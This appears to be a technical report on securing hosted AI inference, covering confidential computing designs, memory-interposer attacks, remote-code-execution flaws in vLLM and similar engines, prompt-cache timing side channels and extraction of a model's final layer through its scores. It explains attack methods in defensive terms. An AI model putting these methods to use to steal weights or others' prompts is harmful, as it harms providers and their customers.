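Other companies can build similar services from commercial hardware. NVIDIA's H100 and later accelerators have a confidential mode. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the accelerator receives encrypted data, decrypts it only in its own memory, switches off debugging features that could reveal it, and can attest to its own state. The main processor usually needs its own protected area too, because it prepares the data for the accelerator. The mode can protect prompts, weights or both from the machine's operator, depending on which data the service keeps encrypted everywhere else.

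Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic wrote their design for cases where the model owner, data owner and cloud provider do not fully trust each other. The model's weights stay encrypted in storage. To load them, the protected program sends an attestation to a separate key server, which releases the decryption key only if the measurement matches an approved program. The key server's role is much like the iPhone's in PCC. If customers' prompts also need protection, their software can check the same attestation and encrypt the prompts so that only the protected program can decrypt them.

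For this to convince everyone, outsiders need to examine the program that handles the decrypted data. It can be public because it is only a loader, and the valuable weights arrive separately, encrypted. Under the design, the build should also be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program. Customers can then check that the program running on the server matches the code they or their experts have read.

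The paper proposes a design and does not describe Anthropic's live service. When Anthropic announced the paper, it said that it was researching and building confidential inference. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system modelled on Apple's, notes that the paper included no implementation that others could deploy.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a working service in which Gemini models process sensitive data from users' devices on Google's own accelerators, called TPUs. Like PCC, the service deletes data after use, has no administrator shell and hides users' internet addresses behind a relay. The servers that pass requests to the TPUs run in virtual machines protected by AMD's hardware.

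Google describes the data as unavailable to anyone except the user, "including Google". After 100 person-days of work for Google, the security company NCC Group found strong protection against a rogue administrator but concluded that Google as an organisation could still expose the data (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*). A central internal system checks the servers' attestations and authorises them to receive data. Google could make that system approve a modified server that copies users' requests. Google also designs the TPUs, so it could build in a hidden way to extract data.

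The second objection also applies to Apple, which designs both the chips and the software on its nodes. But Apple would find it harder to change the software unnoticed, because users' devices check each node against a public log. In November 2025, Google published only hashes of its programs, and outside experts could not yet inspect the attestations. Google planned to change this. In 2026, *OpenPcc* still described Google's claims as hard to verify, because the software was closed and no compiled version was available.

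| System | User's data | Model weights | Whom it is meant to keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Protected | Protected against tampering; secrecy is not a stated aim | Apple's staff, data-centre operators and, for the largest model, Google |
| NVIDIA's confidential mode | Protected if the service is set up for it | Protected if the service is set up for it | The operator of the machine, such as a cloud company |
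| Google's Private AI Compute | Protected | Secrecy is not a stated aim | Outside attackers and individual Google insiders |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Optional | Optional | The cloud provider; also the model's owner if customers can verify the program |

### The cost in speed

Encryption slows inference mainly when data moves between the main processor and the accelerator. Once the data is in the accelerator's memory, computation runs at nearly its usual speed. The delay matters less for large models because they do a lot of computation for each piece of text.

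The company Phala tested NVIDIA's confidential mode in 2024 and found that it slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The slowdown fell to almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that throughput on the H100 dropped by 4–8%, and that this loss also shrank as the workload grew. When they ran Meta's Llama 2 models on protected Intel processors without an accelerator, throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by up to 20%.

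These slowdowns are small enough that speed alone is not a good reason for a provider to reject confidential computing. However, the results come from the H100, and a leading model needs many accelerators that constantly exchange data. Protecting the connections between them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic left outside the scope of their design, could slow the service further.

### Physical attacks

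Confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the server's operator, who can often open the case. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. An attacker needs physical access to install the interposer and, in practice, control of the server's ordinary software.

Battering RAM, by a team that included researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that cost about $50. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory, then redirects the processor to memory locations the attacker chose. The team could read and change data protected by Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects individual programs. They could also make a tampered virtual machine pass attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines.

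WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only recorded the data passing between the processor and memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel's memory encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, so the researchers could recognise repeated values. They used this to recover the key with which an SGX server signs its attestations.

Both attacks worked on DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, which also involved researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the method to the newer DDR5 for a similar price. It recovered secret keys, including attestation keys, from servers protected by Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It also showed how forged attestations could undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode without breaking into the accelerator's own memory.

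An attestation key is more valuable to a thief than the contents of one server's memory, because the thief can use it to sign a false measurement for a machine that has no protection. A client that relied on this signature would see a measurement matching the expected software, accept the machine as genuine and send it data that the machine could read.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. This is a serious gap for customers who want protection from their cloud provider, because the provider controls the building. The gap also matters for protecting model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND's two highest security levels require the protected hardware to withstand physical attacks, so commercial confidential computing cannot meet those levels without further protection.

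The same interposers would not fit Apple's own PCC nodes, because the memory in Apple's chips is in the same package as the processor rather than in removable modules. This makes an attack harder but does not rule it out, and Apple tries to make such attacks expensive and difficult to aim at one person. AFM 3 Cloud Pro is more exposed because it relies on TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, both of which TEE.fail affected. Apple's record of approved hardware should prevent an attacker from using a key stolen from an arbitrary Intel server, so the attacker would need to reach a machine in Apple's fleet at Google and also defeat the second manufacturer's attestation.

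### Flaws that attestation does not catch

Attestation can confirm that a node is running exactly the approved program, but the program may contain a vulnerability. If a specially written request lets an attacker run commands inside the protected area, the node still has the approved software and a genuine key, so the next user's device accepts it and sends text that the attacker can read. The next section describes a flaw in the vLLM engine that allowed remote code execution through a media file, which attestation would not have prevented.

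Apple tries to limit the damage from such flaws. It wrote the parts of PCC that control inference and distribute requests in Swift, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. A separate process handles each request first, so a flaw in that process does not immediately expose everything else. Apple also pays researchers who find weaknesses. SecurityWeek reported rewards of $50,000 to $1 million, with categories for accidental data leaks and remote code execution.

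Outside reviews of similar systems have found problems. Anderson and colleagues found that an attacker might identify some of Google's users from the timing of traffic through the relay, but considered this difficult to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users hides the pattern. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Trail of Bits found a flaw in Meta's Private Processing that could also have revealed who sent a request.

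Misconfiguration can undo the protection too. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the weights are only as safe as the rules on the key server. Many companies would use their cloud provider's key service for convenience. An attacker who takes over the company's administrator account there can edit the rules and decrypt the weights without compromising the protected program.

If a company fixes a flaw but forgets to withdraw the old version's permission to receive keys, an attacker can start the old version and exploit the flaw. The attestation will be genuine because that version was once approved. The company can prevent this by removing the permission as soon as it retires the old version.

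Confidential computing also does little to prevent the use of stolen API keys, because a protected server will answer anyone who presents a valid key, whether customer or thief.

Customers cannot add these protections to a service on their own. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 proposed defences and found that none of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider worked without the provider's cooperation. The clinic can choose a provider that offers confidential inference, if one has a suitable model. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, describes a version of the company's service that is meant to keep prompts and answers from the operator of the underlying infrastructure. The clinic would still need software that checks the attestation before sending the letter, and someone it trusts would need to have examined the program that receives it.

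## A flaw in the vLLM inference engine: how a media file could take over a server

Many hosted models accept images and video as well as text, and the service has to decode these files before the model can use them. In February 2026 the developers of vLLM, the open-source inference engine described in the first section, published an advisory about a vulnerability that let an attacker take over the server with a specially made video. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2026-22778 in a public register of known flaws and has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

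### From an error message to control of the server

A running program keeps its data and instructions at numbered addresses in memory. To run their own commands, attackers usually have to overwrite data in the right place, so they need to know some of these addresses. Operating systems make this harder with address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which moves parts of the program to different addresses each time it starts. An attacker who guesses an address wrongly will usually crash the program, which the operator may notice.

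vLLM revealed one of the addresses in an error message. When a customer sent an image that the software library PIL could not read, PIL produced an error containing an address from the heap, the part of memory where a program stores data it creates while running. vLLM then returned the error to the customer. According to NVD, the American government's vulnerability database, this cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight. At one guess a second, trying 4 billion addresses would take more than a century.

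The address alone did not let anyone run commands. The second flaw was in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store video frames. FFmpeg is media software included in OpenCV, the library vLLM uses to decode video. The decoder could write more data to a block of memory than the block could hold, and the excess overwrote whatever came next. An attacker who controlled the excess and knew roughly where things were in memory could make the server run their commands.

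vLLM's developers had not written the faulty decoder. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists it as a separate vulnerability, CVE-2025-9951, on which the attack on vLLM depends. An operator who reviewed only vLLM's own code would have missed it.

### Which services were exposed

The flaw affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), which reproduces the developers' advisory, states that only services running a video model were at risk. A service that accepted images but not video could presumably still reveal the address, but this attack could not proceed to its second step.

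By default, a vLLM server does not require an API key, so anyone who could reach it could attack it. Turning on API keys did not help, because the server processed requests to one address before checking the key. A gateway that checked keys itself and blocked that address would have kept out strangers but not paying customers, and almost anyone can become a customer of a public service.

Version 0.14.1 removes memory addresses from the error messages and uses a newer OpenCV. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* advised operators who could not upgrade to consider switching off video models. Red Hat, which sells products that include vLLM, found no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability, and its customers depended on it for corrected versions. According to NVD's change history, Red Hat added the fixed builds of one product, AI Inference Server 3.3, on 29 June,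 almost five months after the advisory.

There is no public evidence that criminals have used the flaw. In October 2026, the security-testing site Pentest-Tools's entry *vLLM 0.8.3* listed the flaw as not being in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. This is weak reassurance, because a successful intrusion may go unnoticed.

### Why inference engines attract such flaws

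Plain text needs little processing before it reaches a model, but images and video need complex decoders. These are often written in languages such as C, which do not stop a program from writing outside the memory set aside for it. An engine that accepts images and video from customers has to run these decoders on untrusted files.

Customers can also send prompt embeddings to vLLM. These are the lists of numbers that a model would otherwise compute from the text, and vLLM read them with a PyTorch function called torch.load. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes how a malformed list could make the engine write outside its allotted memory, which would crash it and might let an attacker run commands. vLLM's developers had turned on the function's safer mode, but vLLM also relied on PyTorch to check whether one compressed type of list was valid, and PyTorch 2.8.0 had stopped doing so by default.

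A second source of flaws is the traffic between an engine's own machines. To send a Python object over a network, one program turns it into bytes (serialisation) and another rebuilds it (deserialisation). Python's usual format for this, pickle, can contain instructions that run while the receiving program rebuilds the object. Anyone who can send a pickled object to a program that rebuilds it can therefore run commands on that program's machine.

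Older versions of vLLM could use the PyNcclPipe service, which accepted pickled objects, to move the KV cache between machines. Operators could give the service a private network address to keep outsiders from connecting, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that the underlying PyTorch component ignored this setting and listened on all the machine's addresses. An operator who had followed the instructions could still be exposed to the internet unless a firewall blocked the connection. PyTorch's developers considered the behaviour intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround that made the service listen only on the chosen address. Three parties reported the problem independently, which suggests that it was not hard to find.

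Many companies download open models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and some of these models also include Python programs that the engine needs to run them. A vLLM setting called trust_remote_code lets the operator refuse such programs. For parts of two models, Nemotron-VL and Kimi K2.5, vLLM's developers had permanently set it to "true". A malicious copy of either model could therefore run commands on the server even if the operator had chosen "false". According to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), this error remained after two earlier patches for similar problems because it was in a different part of the code.

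Another flaw of this type became public in June 2026. vLLM's developers had written a safety check as an "assert", a statement that Python skips in its optimised mode. In that mode, a malicious model could run any code, according to NVD. A provider that serves only models it trained itself faces little risk from either flaw. Companies that download models can follow the advice in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* to load only trusted ones and restrict the server's access to outside collections.

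| Flaw in vLLM | What the attacker needs | Vulnerable versions | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media decoding | To send a video to a video model | 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 | 0.14.1 |
| Prompt embeddings | Access to the API | 0.10.2 and 0.11.0 | 0.11.1 |
| PyNcclPipe | A connection to a port meant for the operator's own machines | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | 0.8.5 |
| Permanent trust_remote_code | An operator who loads a malicious model | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 |
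| Skipped safety check | The same, with Python in optimised mode | All before 0.22.0 | 0.22.0 |

Engines also change quickly, because developers compete to make them faster and to support each new model. In early February 2026, version 0.14.1 fixed the media flaw. By late March operators needed 0.18.0 to close the trust_remote_code flaw, and by late June they needed 0.22.0. That version still had a weakness that remained until 0.25.0. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes how an attacker could use up the memory of a server running Nemotron-VL, which would interrupt the service but not give the attacker control of the server.

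### How copied code spread one mistake

Fast development also encourages developers to borrow code. In November 2025 Oligo Security traced one unsafe pattern, which it named ShadowMQ, through several engines. The pattern combines pickle with ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. ZeroMQ's Python version has a convenient function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. The engines used this function on network connections without checking who sent the messages.

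Oligo first found the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that carries only data. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. SGLang's vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

Each project that had copied the code had to find and correct the flaw in its own copy, and the solutions differed. NVIDIA added a cryptographic check on the sender, while Modular switched to a safer format. vLLM's developers made a new version of the engine's core the default and left the flaw in the old one, as the first section described. When Oligo published its report, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

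Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. It did not say how many would have accepted a malicious object, so some may not have been vulnerable. SGLang's list of adopters includes xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but a company can use SGLang without exposing the vulnerable connection.

The same mistake kept appearing in 2026. Orca Security found three unsafe uses of deserialisation in SGLang, two of which allowed outsiders to run commands if the relevant features were reachable over a network. *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), from the Spanish agency INCIBE, gives one of them a severity score of 9.8. In July, INCIBE listed another in a different part of SGLang. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* points out that a third engine, LMDeploy, checked that each message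 was of the expected type only after unpickling it, when any malicious instructions would already have run.

The next case, in October, involved LMCache, a program that stores the KV cache for engines such as vLLM. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported no fix, although OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists only versions before 0.5.6 as vulnerable. Pickle is convenient enough for several teams to make the same mistake independently, so these later cases do not prove that developers copied the code.

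Internal connections would still be unsafe to open to strangers if pickle were replaced. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a flaw, caused by a missing memory check, in the optional program that lets llama.cpp, another popular engine, spread a model over several machines. An operator can reduce the risk from all these flaws by blocking all incoming connections except those to the API, as vLLM's security guide advises.

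### Bugs that appear only when requests overlap

All the flaws described so far involve a malicious file, message or model. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs that ordinary requests can trigger when they arrive together. Fuzzing means giving a program many automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. Most fuzzers vary one input at a time, but their tool, GRIEF, varies a whole set of requests and when each one is sent.

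Each timetable lists when simulated customers send, cancel or abandon requests. GRIEF changes the timing, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different timetables. It runs each version on a live engine while measuring delays, memory use and KV cache activity. It keeps the timetables that put unusual pressure on the engine and varies them further.

If an answer looks wrong, GRIEF replays the request under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. It ignores the difference if the two tokens were almost equally likely, because harmless rounding can change which one is chosen. A large gap in probability suggests a real fault. Rinberg and colleagues' method for detecting stolen weights hidden in answers relies on much the same distinction.

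Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang, running a small Qwen model for eight hours on each. They reported 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the engines' developers confirmed 10. Two have received CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown by type adds up to only 13:

| Type of bug | Found in vLLM | Found in SGLang | Confirmed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts another's stored data or answer | 5 | 2 | 7 |
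| One request severely slows others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The engine crashes or stops responding | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To see what a corrupted KV cache could do, the researchers gave a larger Qwen model school maths problems. They ran each problem alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside one that triggered the bug. In one problem, a mother receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone, but in all ten trials with the triggering request it left out the first 24 and answered 63. The wrong answer was fluent, and the server reported no error. For the clinic, a summary that silently left out one of a patient's medicines could be more dangerous than a crash.

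The attacker had little control over these errors. When the researchers replaced the triggering prompt with unrelated text, the wrong answers stayed exactly the same, so the attacker could not dictate an answer, and there was no sign that text from one request had leaked into the other.

The slowdown was easier to exploit. One client repeatedly sent a valid type of request to vLLM while eight others used the server normally. Before the attack, the eight clients typically waited 12 milliseconds for the first token of an answer. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of almost 19 seconds. The server recovered when the attack ended. Limiting each customer's simultaneous requests would not have helped, because the attacker sent only one at a time.

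The crash occurred when SGLang served several LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt one model to different customers. GRIEF found it within about two minutes. Replaying the timetable of 53 events crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds, although every request in it was valid.

None of the three bugs that the researchers examined in detail let an attacker run commands or read the weights. The researchers tested only their own servers, so the results do not show how well a commercial provider's limits and monitoring would protect against such bugs. But finding this many bugs in two widely used engines so quickly suggests that ordinary testing misses many of them.

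### What an attacker holds after a takeover

An attacker who exploits the media flaw can run commands with the permissions of the server process. If the decoder runs under the same account and on the same machine as the engine, these permissions may extend to everything the engine uses. The attacker could then read other customers' prompts and answers, copy the model weights from memory or storage, and alter answers before the server sends them.

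The server process also has credentials, often in its environment variables. A key to the storage that holds the weights may open other files too, and an attacker can use it from elsewhere until the operator replaces it. If the service runs on several machines, the attacker may be able to take over the rest. OSV describes this risk for the old vLLM core, in which the other machines unpickle what the main one sends, so whoever controls the main machine can control them all.

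An egress limit would do little to protect customers' text. At the 10 Mbit/s from the earlier example, an attacker could copy a thousand patients' letters of 5 kB each in four seconds.

### Reducing the damage

A provider can decode media in a separate process that has no credentials, no network connection and no access to the weights. The process receives one file, returns the uncompressed images and shuts down. An attacker who exploited the decoder would then control a process that held little besides the video they had sent. The engine would still have to check the size and format of the returned images, so that the attacker could not use them to exploit another flaw.

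Decoding media in a separate process slows the service somewhat, because it has to start the process and copy the images. One second of uncompressed full-HD video at 30 frames per second takes up almost 190 MB, although models usually receive far fewer frames. Separate decoding also doesn't protect against malicious code in a model, because that code runs inside the engine.

Blocking general outbound connections makes it harder for an intruder to receive instructions, upload data or reach other systems. vLLM normally downloads a video from the web address in a customer's request, so the provider would need either a separate program to fetch files or a short list of permitted websites, which vLLM has a setting for. Blocking connections may not prevent the takeover itself, because customers can also put media directly in a request. The intruder can still hide data in the service's answers,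 as the section on Anthropic explained.

Providers often run the engine in a container, which gives a program its own view of the files and other programs on a machine while sharing the machine's operating system. An unprivileged container also denies the program administrative rights. Such a container can keep an intruder away from other services on the machine, but not from the weights and prompts, which the engine needs inside the container.

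Containers have flaws too. In July 2025 NVIDIA published a fix for CVE-2025-23266, a vulnerability in the toolkit that gives containers access to its GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a helper program with administrative rights on the host machine accepted settings from the container. A malicious container could use those settings to make the helper run its code and take complete control of the host. The flaw had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and affected every version of the toolkit up to and including 1.17.7, though some early versions were vulnerable only in one mode.

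Taking over vLLM was not enough to exploit this second flaw, because the attacker also had to start a specially prepared container. The danger was greatest at cloud companies that let customers run their own containers on shared machines, where one customer could have reached other customers' data and models. Wiz, which had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, concluded that "containers are not a strong security barrier". It recommends at least one stronger barrier between customers, such as separate virtual machines, each with its own operating system.

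Quick patching shortens the time in which an attacker can use a known flaw. CISA found that attackers were exploiting a vulnerability in Ray, a framework for running machine-learning programs on many machines, and gave American federal agencies three days to fix it, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*. The flaw had been public since November 2025. To patch this fast, a provider needs an up-to-date list of the libraries in its engine, including decoders, and a way to test a new version within hours.

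When no fix is available, as The Hacker News reported for LMCache, the provider has to switch off the vulnerable feature or block access to it. A patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so if there are signs of a takeover, the provider needs to rebuild the machine from a clean copy and replace every credential that the server process could read.

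## Shared prompt caches: how a normal request can reveal another customer's text

An attacker can sometimes learn something about other customers' text by sending a normal request and timing the response, without needing a software flaw like the one in vLLM's video handling. As the first section explained, the inference engine reuses results from its KV cache when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. This reuse, called prefix caching, saves the provider computing time and gives the customer a faster answer.

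A cache hit shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the answer. If all customers share one cache, a fast first token can mean that someone else recently sent the same text.

If the clinic uses a standard referral letter that an attacker has also seen, with the diagnosis near the top, the attacker can send the letter to the same service several times with a different diagnosis each time. The version that gets the fastest answer is probably the one the clinic sent. This works only if the attacker knows everything that comes before the diagnosis, including the clinic's standing instructions, because the engine stops reusing results at the first difference. vLLM also reuses only complete blocks, so the attacker has to guess the rest of the 16-token block that contains the diagnosis. Forms and templates are therefore much easier targets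 than free text. The attacker also has to act while the results are still in the cache, where they can stay for between a few minutes and a day.

### Why one measurement is not enough

Response times also depend on the network and on how busy the server is. In this invented example, the attacker has timed ten requests:

| Text sent | Time to first token, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Already in the cache | 240, 260, 290, 310, 450 |
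| Not in the cache | 280, 350, 390, 410, 430 |

The service responds to cached text 62 milliseconds faster on average, but the response times for cached and uncached text overlap. An attacker who assumes that any response under 320 milliseconds means the text was cached will recognise four out of five cached texts and wrongly flag one out of five uncached ones.

That error rate is a serious problem for an attacker who has to test many possible texts. If the attacker tries 1,000 texts and only ten are in the cache, they can expect to flag eight of those ten and 198 of the other 990. Fewer than 4% of the flagged texts would have come from another customer.

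The attacker's first request puts the text in the cache, so later requests for the same text will be fast whether or not the clinic ever sent it. Measuring each text several times therefore won't reduce the errors.

### The 2024 audit

Researchers who control both accounts can avoid this problem by using new text for every measurement. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* to find out which providers shared caches between customers. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to first token. The researchers also timed entirely new random prompts for comparison, collecting 250 timings of each kind.

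They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each time t, the test takes the share of repeated prompts answered by then and subtracts the share of new prompts answered by then. The result, D, is the largest of these differences:

D = max [F_repeated(t) − F_new(t)].

In the invented example, four of the five cached texts but only one of the five uncached texts had an answer within 310 milliseconds, so D is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With only five measurements of each kind, a difference this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time even if there were no cache. With 250 of each, the probability of the same difference occurring by chance would be far below the audit's threshold of one in 100 million.

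The researchers first tested for caching within a single account, then between two accounts in the same organisation, and finally between unrelated accounts. A test of a chat model cost at most $8.44.

Researchers tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found caching at eight. At seven of those, unrelated customers shared a cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The chat models tested from OpenAI and Anthropic shared a cache only within each customer organisation, as the companies' documentation said.

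The timing test can miss caching. DeepSeek had a cache and reported the number of cached tokens with each answer, but its response times showed no detectable difference. The reported numbers confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. At a provider that shared its cache between customers, the same numbers would have revealed when a prompt matched another customer's text, without any need to measure response times.

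Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before publication.

The audit proved that customers shared caches, but the researchers could not use this to extract an unknown prompt. Extraction requires finding the right token at every position, and they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token. The time difference also faded as prompts became much shorter than 1,000 tokens. An earlier team had extracted prompts in a simulation. It needed more than 200 measurements per token on average, and it cleared the cache between measurements, which an outsider cannot do on a commercial service.

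Gu and colleagues concluded from response times that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only model, in which later tokens do not affect the results for earlier ones. OpenAI had not published this. The timing showed that the model could reuse stored results after the end of a prompt changed. In models where every token affects the results for every other token, such a change would make all the stored results useless. The finding is a single detail of the design and does not expose the model's weights.

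### The newest attack and practice in 2026

In *Where the Savings Go* (November 2026), Sun and Xiao present an attack that avoids the problem of repeated measurements. The attacker sends the suspected text only once and watches what happens to other requests sent at almost the same moment.

The method relies on how engines schedule requests. An engine works in steps, each with a maximum number of tokens, and normally takes requests in the order they arrive. If part of a request is in the cache, that request needs less work, and every request waiting behind it moves forward.

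Suppose each step can process 2,000 tokens. The attacker sends a 1,000-token prompt, 900 tokens of which are the suspected text, followed by four unrelated requests of 450 tokens each. If the text is not in the cache, the prompt and the first two requests finish in the first step, and the other two wait for the second step. If the text is in the cache, the prompt needs only 100 tokens of work, and all four requests finish in the first step. The attacker can tell whether the text is cached by counting steps, which is more reliable than comparing individual response times.

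Sun and Xiao measured success as the probability that the attacker says "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability that they say so when it is not. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. The attacker in the invented example, who was right about 80% of cached texts and wrong about 20% of the others, would score 0.6. On an idle vLLM server, the new attack scored almost 0.99 with four requests. With realistic traffic at up to half the server's capacity, it still scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

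These experiments used the researchers' own servers, and a large commercial service would be harder to attack. Other customers' requests must not arrive during the measurement, so the attacker has to send everything in a short burst, which in one setting was 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds. On the GPU tested, the attacker had an 80% chance of an undisturbed measurement only if fewer than about ten other requests a second reached the server. The attacker can wait for a quiet period, but only while the text remains in the cache. If a service spreads requests over several servers without regard to their caches, each attempt can check only the server it reaches. The attack also only confirms a guess, so finding unknown text would take many attempts.

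Practice has improved since the 2024 audit. According to Sun and Xiao, commercial APIs now limit their caches to an organisation, a workspace or an account. A stranger with a separate account therefore cannot use the attack to check the clinic's prompts at such a service. But this is the providers' own description of their caches, which is weaker evidence than an independent test like that of Gu and colleagues.

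Giving each account its own cache does not protect customers who share an account from one another. Resellers often send many companies' requests through a single account, and Sun and Xiao report seeing resellers that merged their customers' identities in this way. If the clinic bought access from such a reseller, it could share a cache with the reseller's other customers.

### Remedies and their price

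An operator can give each customer a separate cache by including a different secret value, called a salt, when hashing the first block. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so the salt changes them all. Two customers who send identical text then get different hashes, and neither can reuse the other's results. vLLM lets the operator set a salt for each request.

When customers don't share a cache, the engine has to process the same text again for each of them. On the GPU that Sun and Xiao tested, finding 1,024 tokens in the cache saved 68 to 69 milliseconds, so a customer who can no longer use somebody else's results waits about that much longer. The total loss depends on how often this happens. Gu and colleagues expected it to be small, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. That may be too optimistic for popular programs that send the same long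 instructions from thousands of customers' accounts.

| Remedy | What it protects | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each organisation | Text from other organisations | No reuse between organisations |
| Separate cache for each user | Text from colleagues as well | No reuse between colleagues either |
| Delaying answers that use the cache | Hides the faster answer, but other requests still reveal it | Customers lose the extra speed; the provider still saves computing time |
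| Random delays for all answers | Makes measurements less reliable | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, on average, for strong protection |
| No caching of sensitive prompts | Those prompts, if the service recognises them | The engine processes them in full every time |
| No caching at all | All text, and the model's design | All the savings |

Many proposed defences keep a shared cache and try to hide when the engine uses it. One defence delays the fast answer until it looks like a slow one, but the requests behind it still move forward. Sun and Xiao's attack scored between 0.96 and 0.99 against this defence.

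Random delays have to be long to stop the new attack. KVGov, a system presented in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), used random variations of around 20 milliseconds to stop a simulated version of an earlier attack. The new attack still scored above 0.98 with the same variations. Reducing its score to 0.1 on an idle server took average delays 9 to 16 times as long as the time the cache saved, so customers would have been better off without a cache.

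Services can also limit sharing to text that seems harmless. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, describes SafeKV, a system that looks for private information and keeps prompts containing it out of the shared cache. This can preserve much of the benefit of caching for public documents and common instructions. But the system has to recognise what is private, and it may miss a list of medicines that has no name attached but would reveal a great deal to somebody who knows the patient.

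Sun and Xiao also proved that no design can completely avoid this trade-off. If a customer's answers arrive sooner because of what other people sent, the customer can learn something about what they sent from the speed. They show that the benefit a customer gets from the text of k other accounts is at most roughly k times the leakage the provider allows. If the provider allows no leakage, it can still save computing time, but customers get no benefit from each other's text.

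Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust each other. The provider often cannot identify these groups, so a reseller has to send a different salt for each of its customers. A hospital that wants to keep its psychiatric department's prompts separate from other staff's can open a second organisation with the provider, as Gu and colleagues suggest.

### What encrypted packets reveal

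Separate caches do not help against somebody who watches the customer's network connection, such as the operator of a public Wi-Fi network.

Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the letters, but longer text usually makes a longer packet. If an answer begins "The patient has", an observer might infer from the packet sizes that the first three tokens have three, eight and four characters, counting spaces. Many phrases fit that pattern, but fewer texts fit the pattern of a whole paragraph. Gu and colleagues report that Weiss and colleagues used packet sizes in 2024 to recover parts of encrypted answers. Other researchers used the pauses between packets. When a service uses certain methods to speed up its model, those pauses can vary with how predictable the text is.

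Microsoft's Whisper Leak, published in November 2025, combined the sizes and timing of packets to guess the topic of a conversation. The topic alone can be sensitive, for example if somebody asks about an illness or an illegal political movement. The attack does not recover the full text or reveal anything about the weights.

Providers can add random text to each packet to hide its length, which uses slightly more data. They can also send several tokens at a time, but the answer then appears less smoothly.

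### Recovering one layer of a model

Customers have also learned some of a model's weights through the normal interface. In 2024, two teams showed that a model's scores for possible next tokens can reveal the size and weights of its final layer. Researchers recovered this layer from the OpenAI models mentioned in the first section.

The final layer turns a list of internal numbers, h, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If W is the table of weights in that layer, then

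scores = Wh.

Suppose h contains 10,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The model produces 100,000 scores that all depend on the same 10,000 numbers. After an attacker has collected 10,000 sufficiently varied sets of scores, every new set is a combination of the earlier ones. The attacker can therefore find the length of h by counting the sets collected before this happens. The attacker can also recover W from the collected scores, except for a change of coordinates that does not affect the scores.

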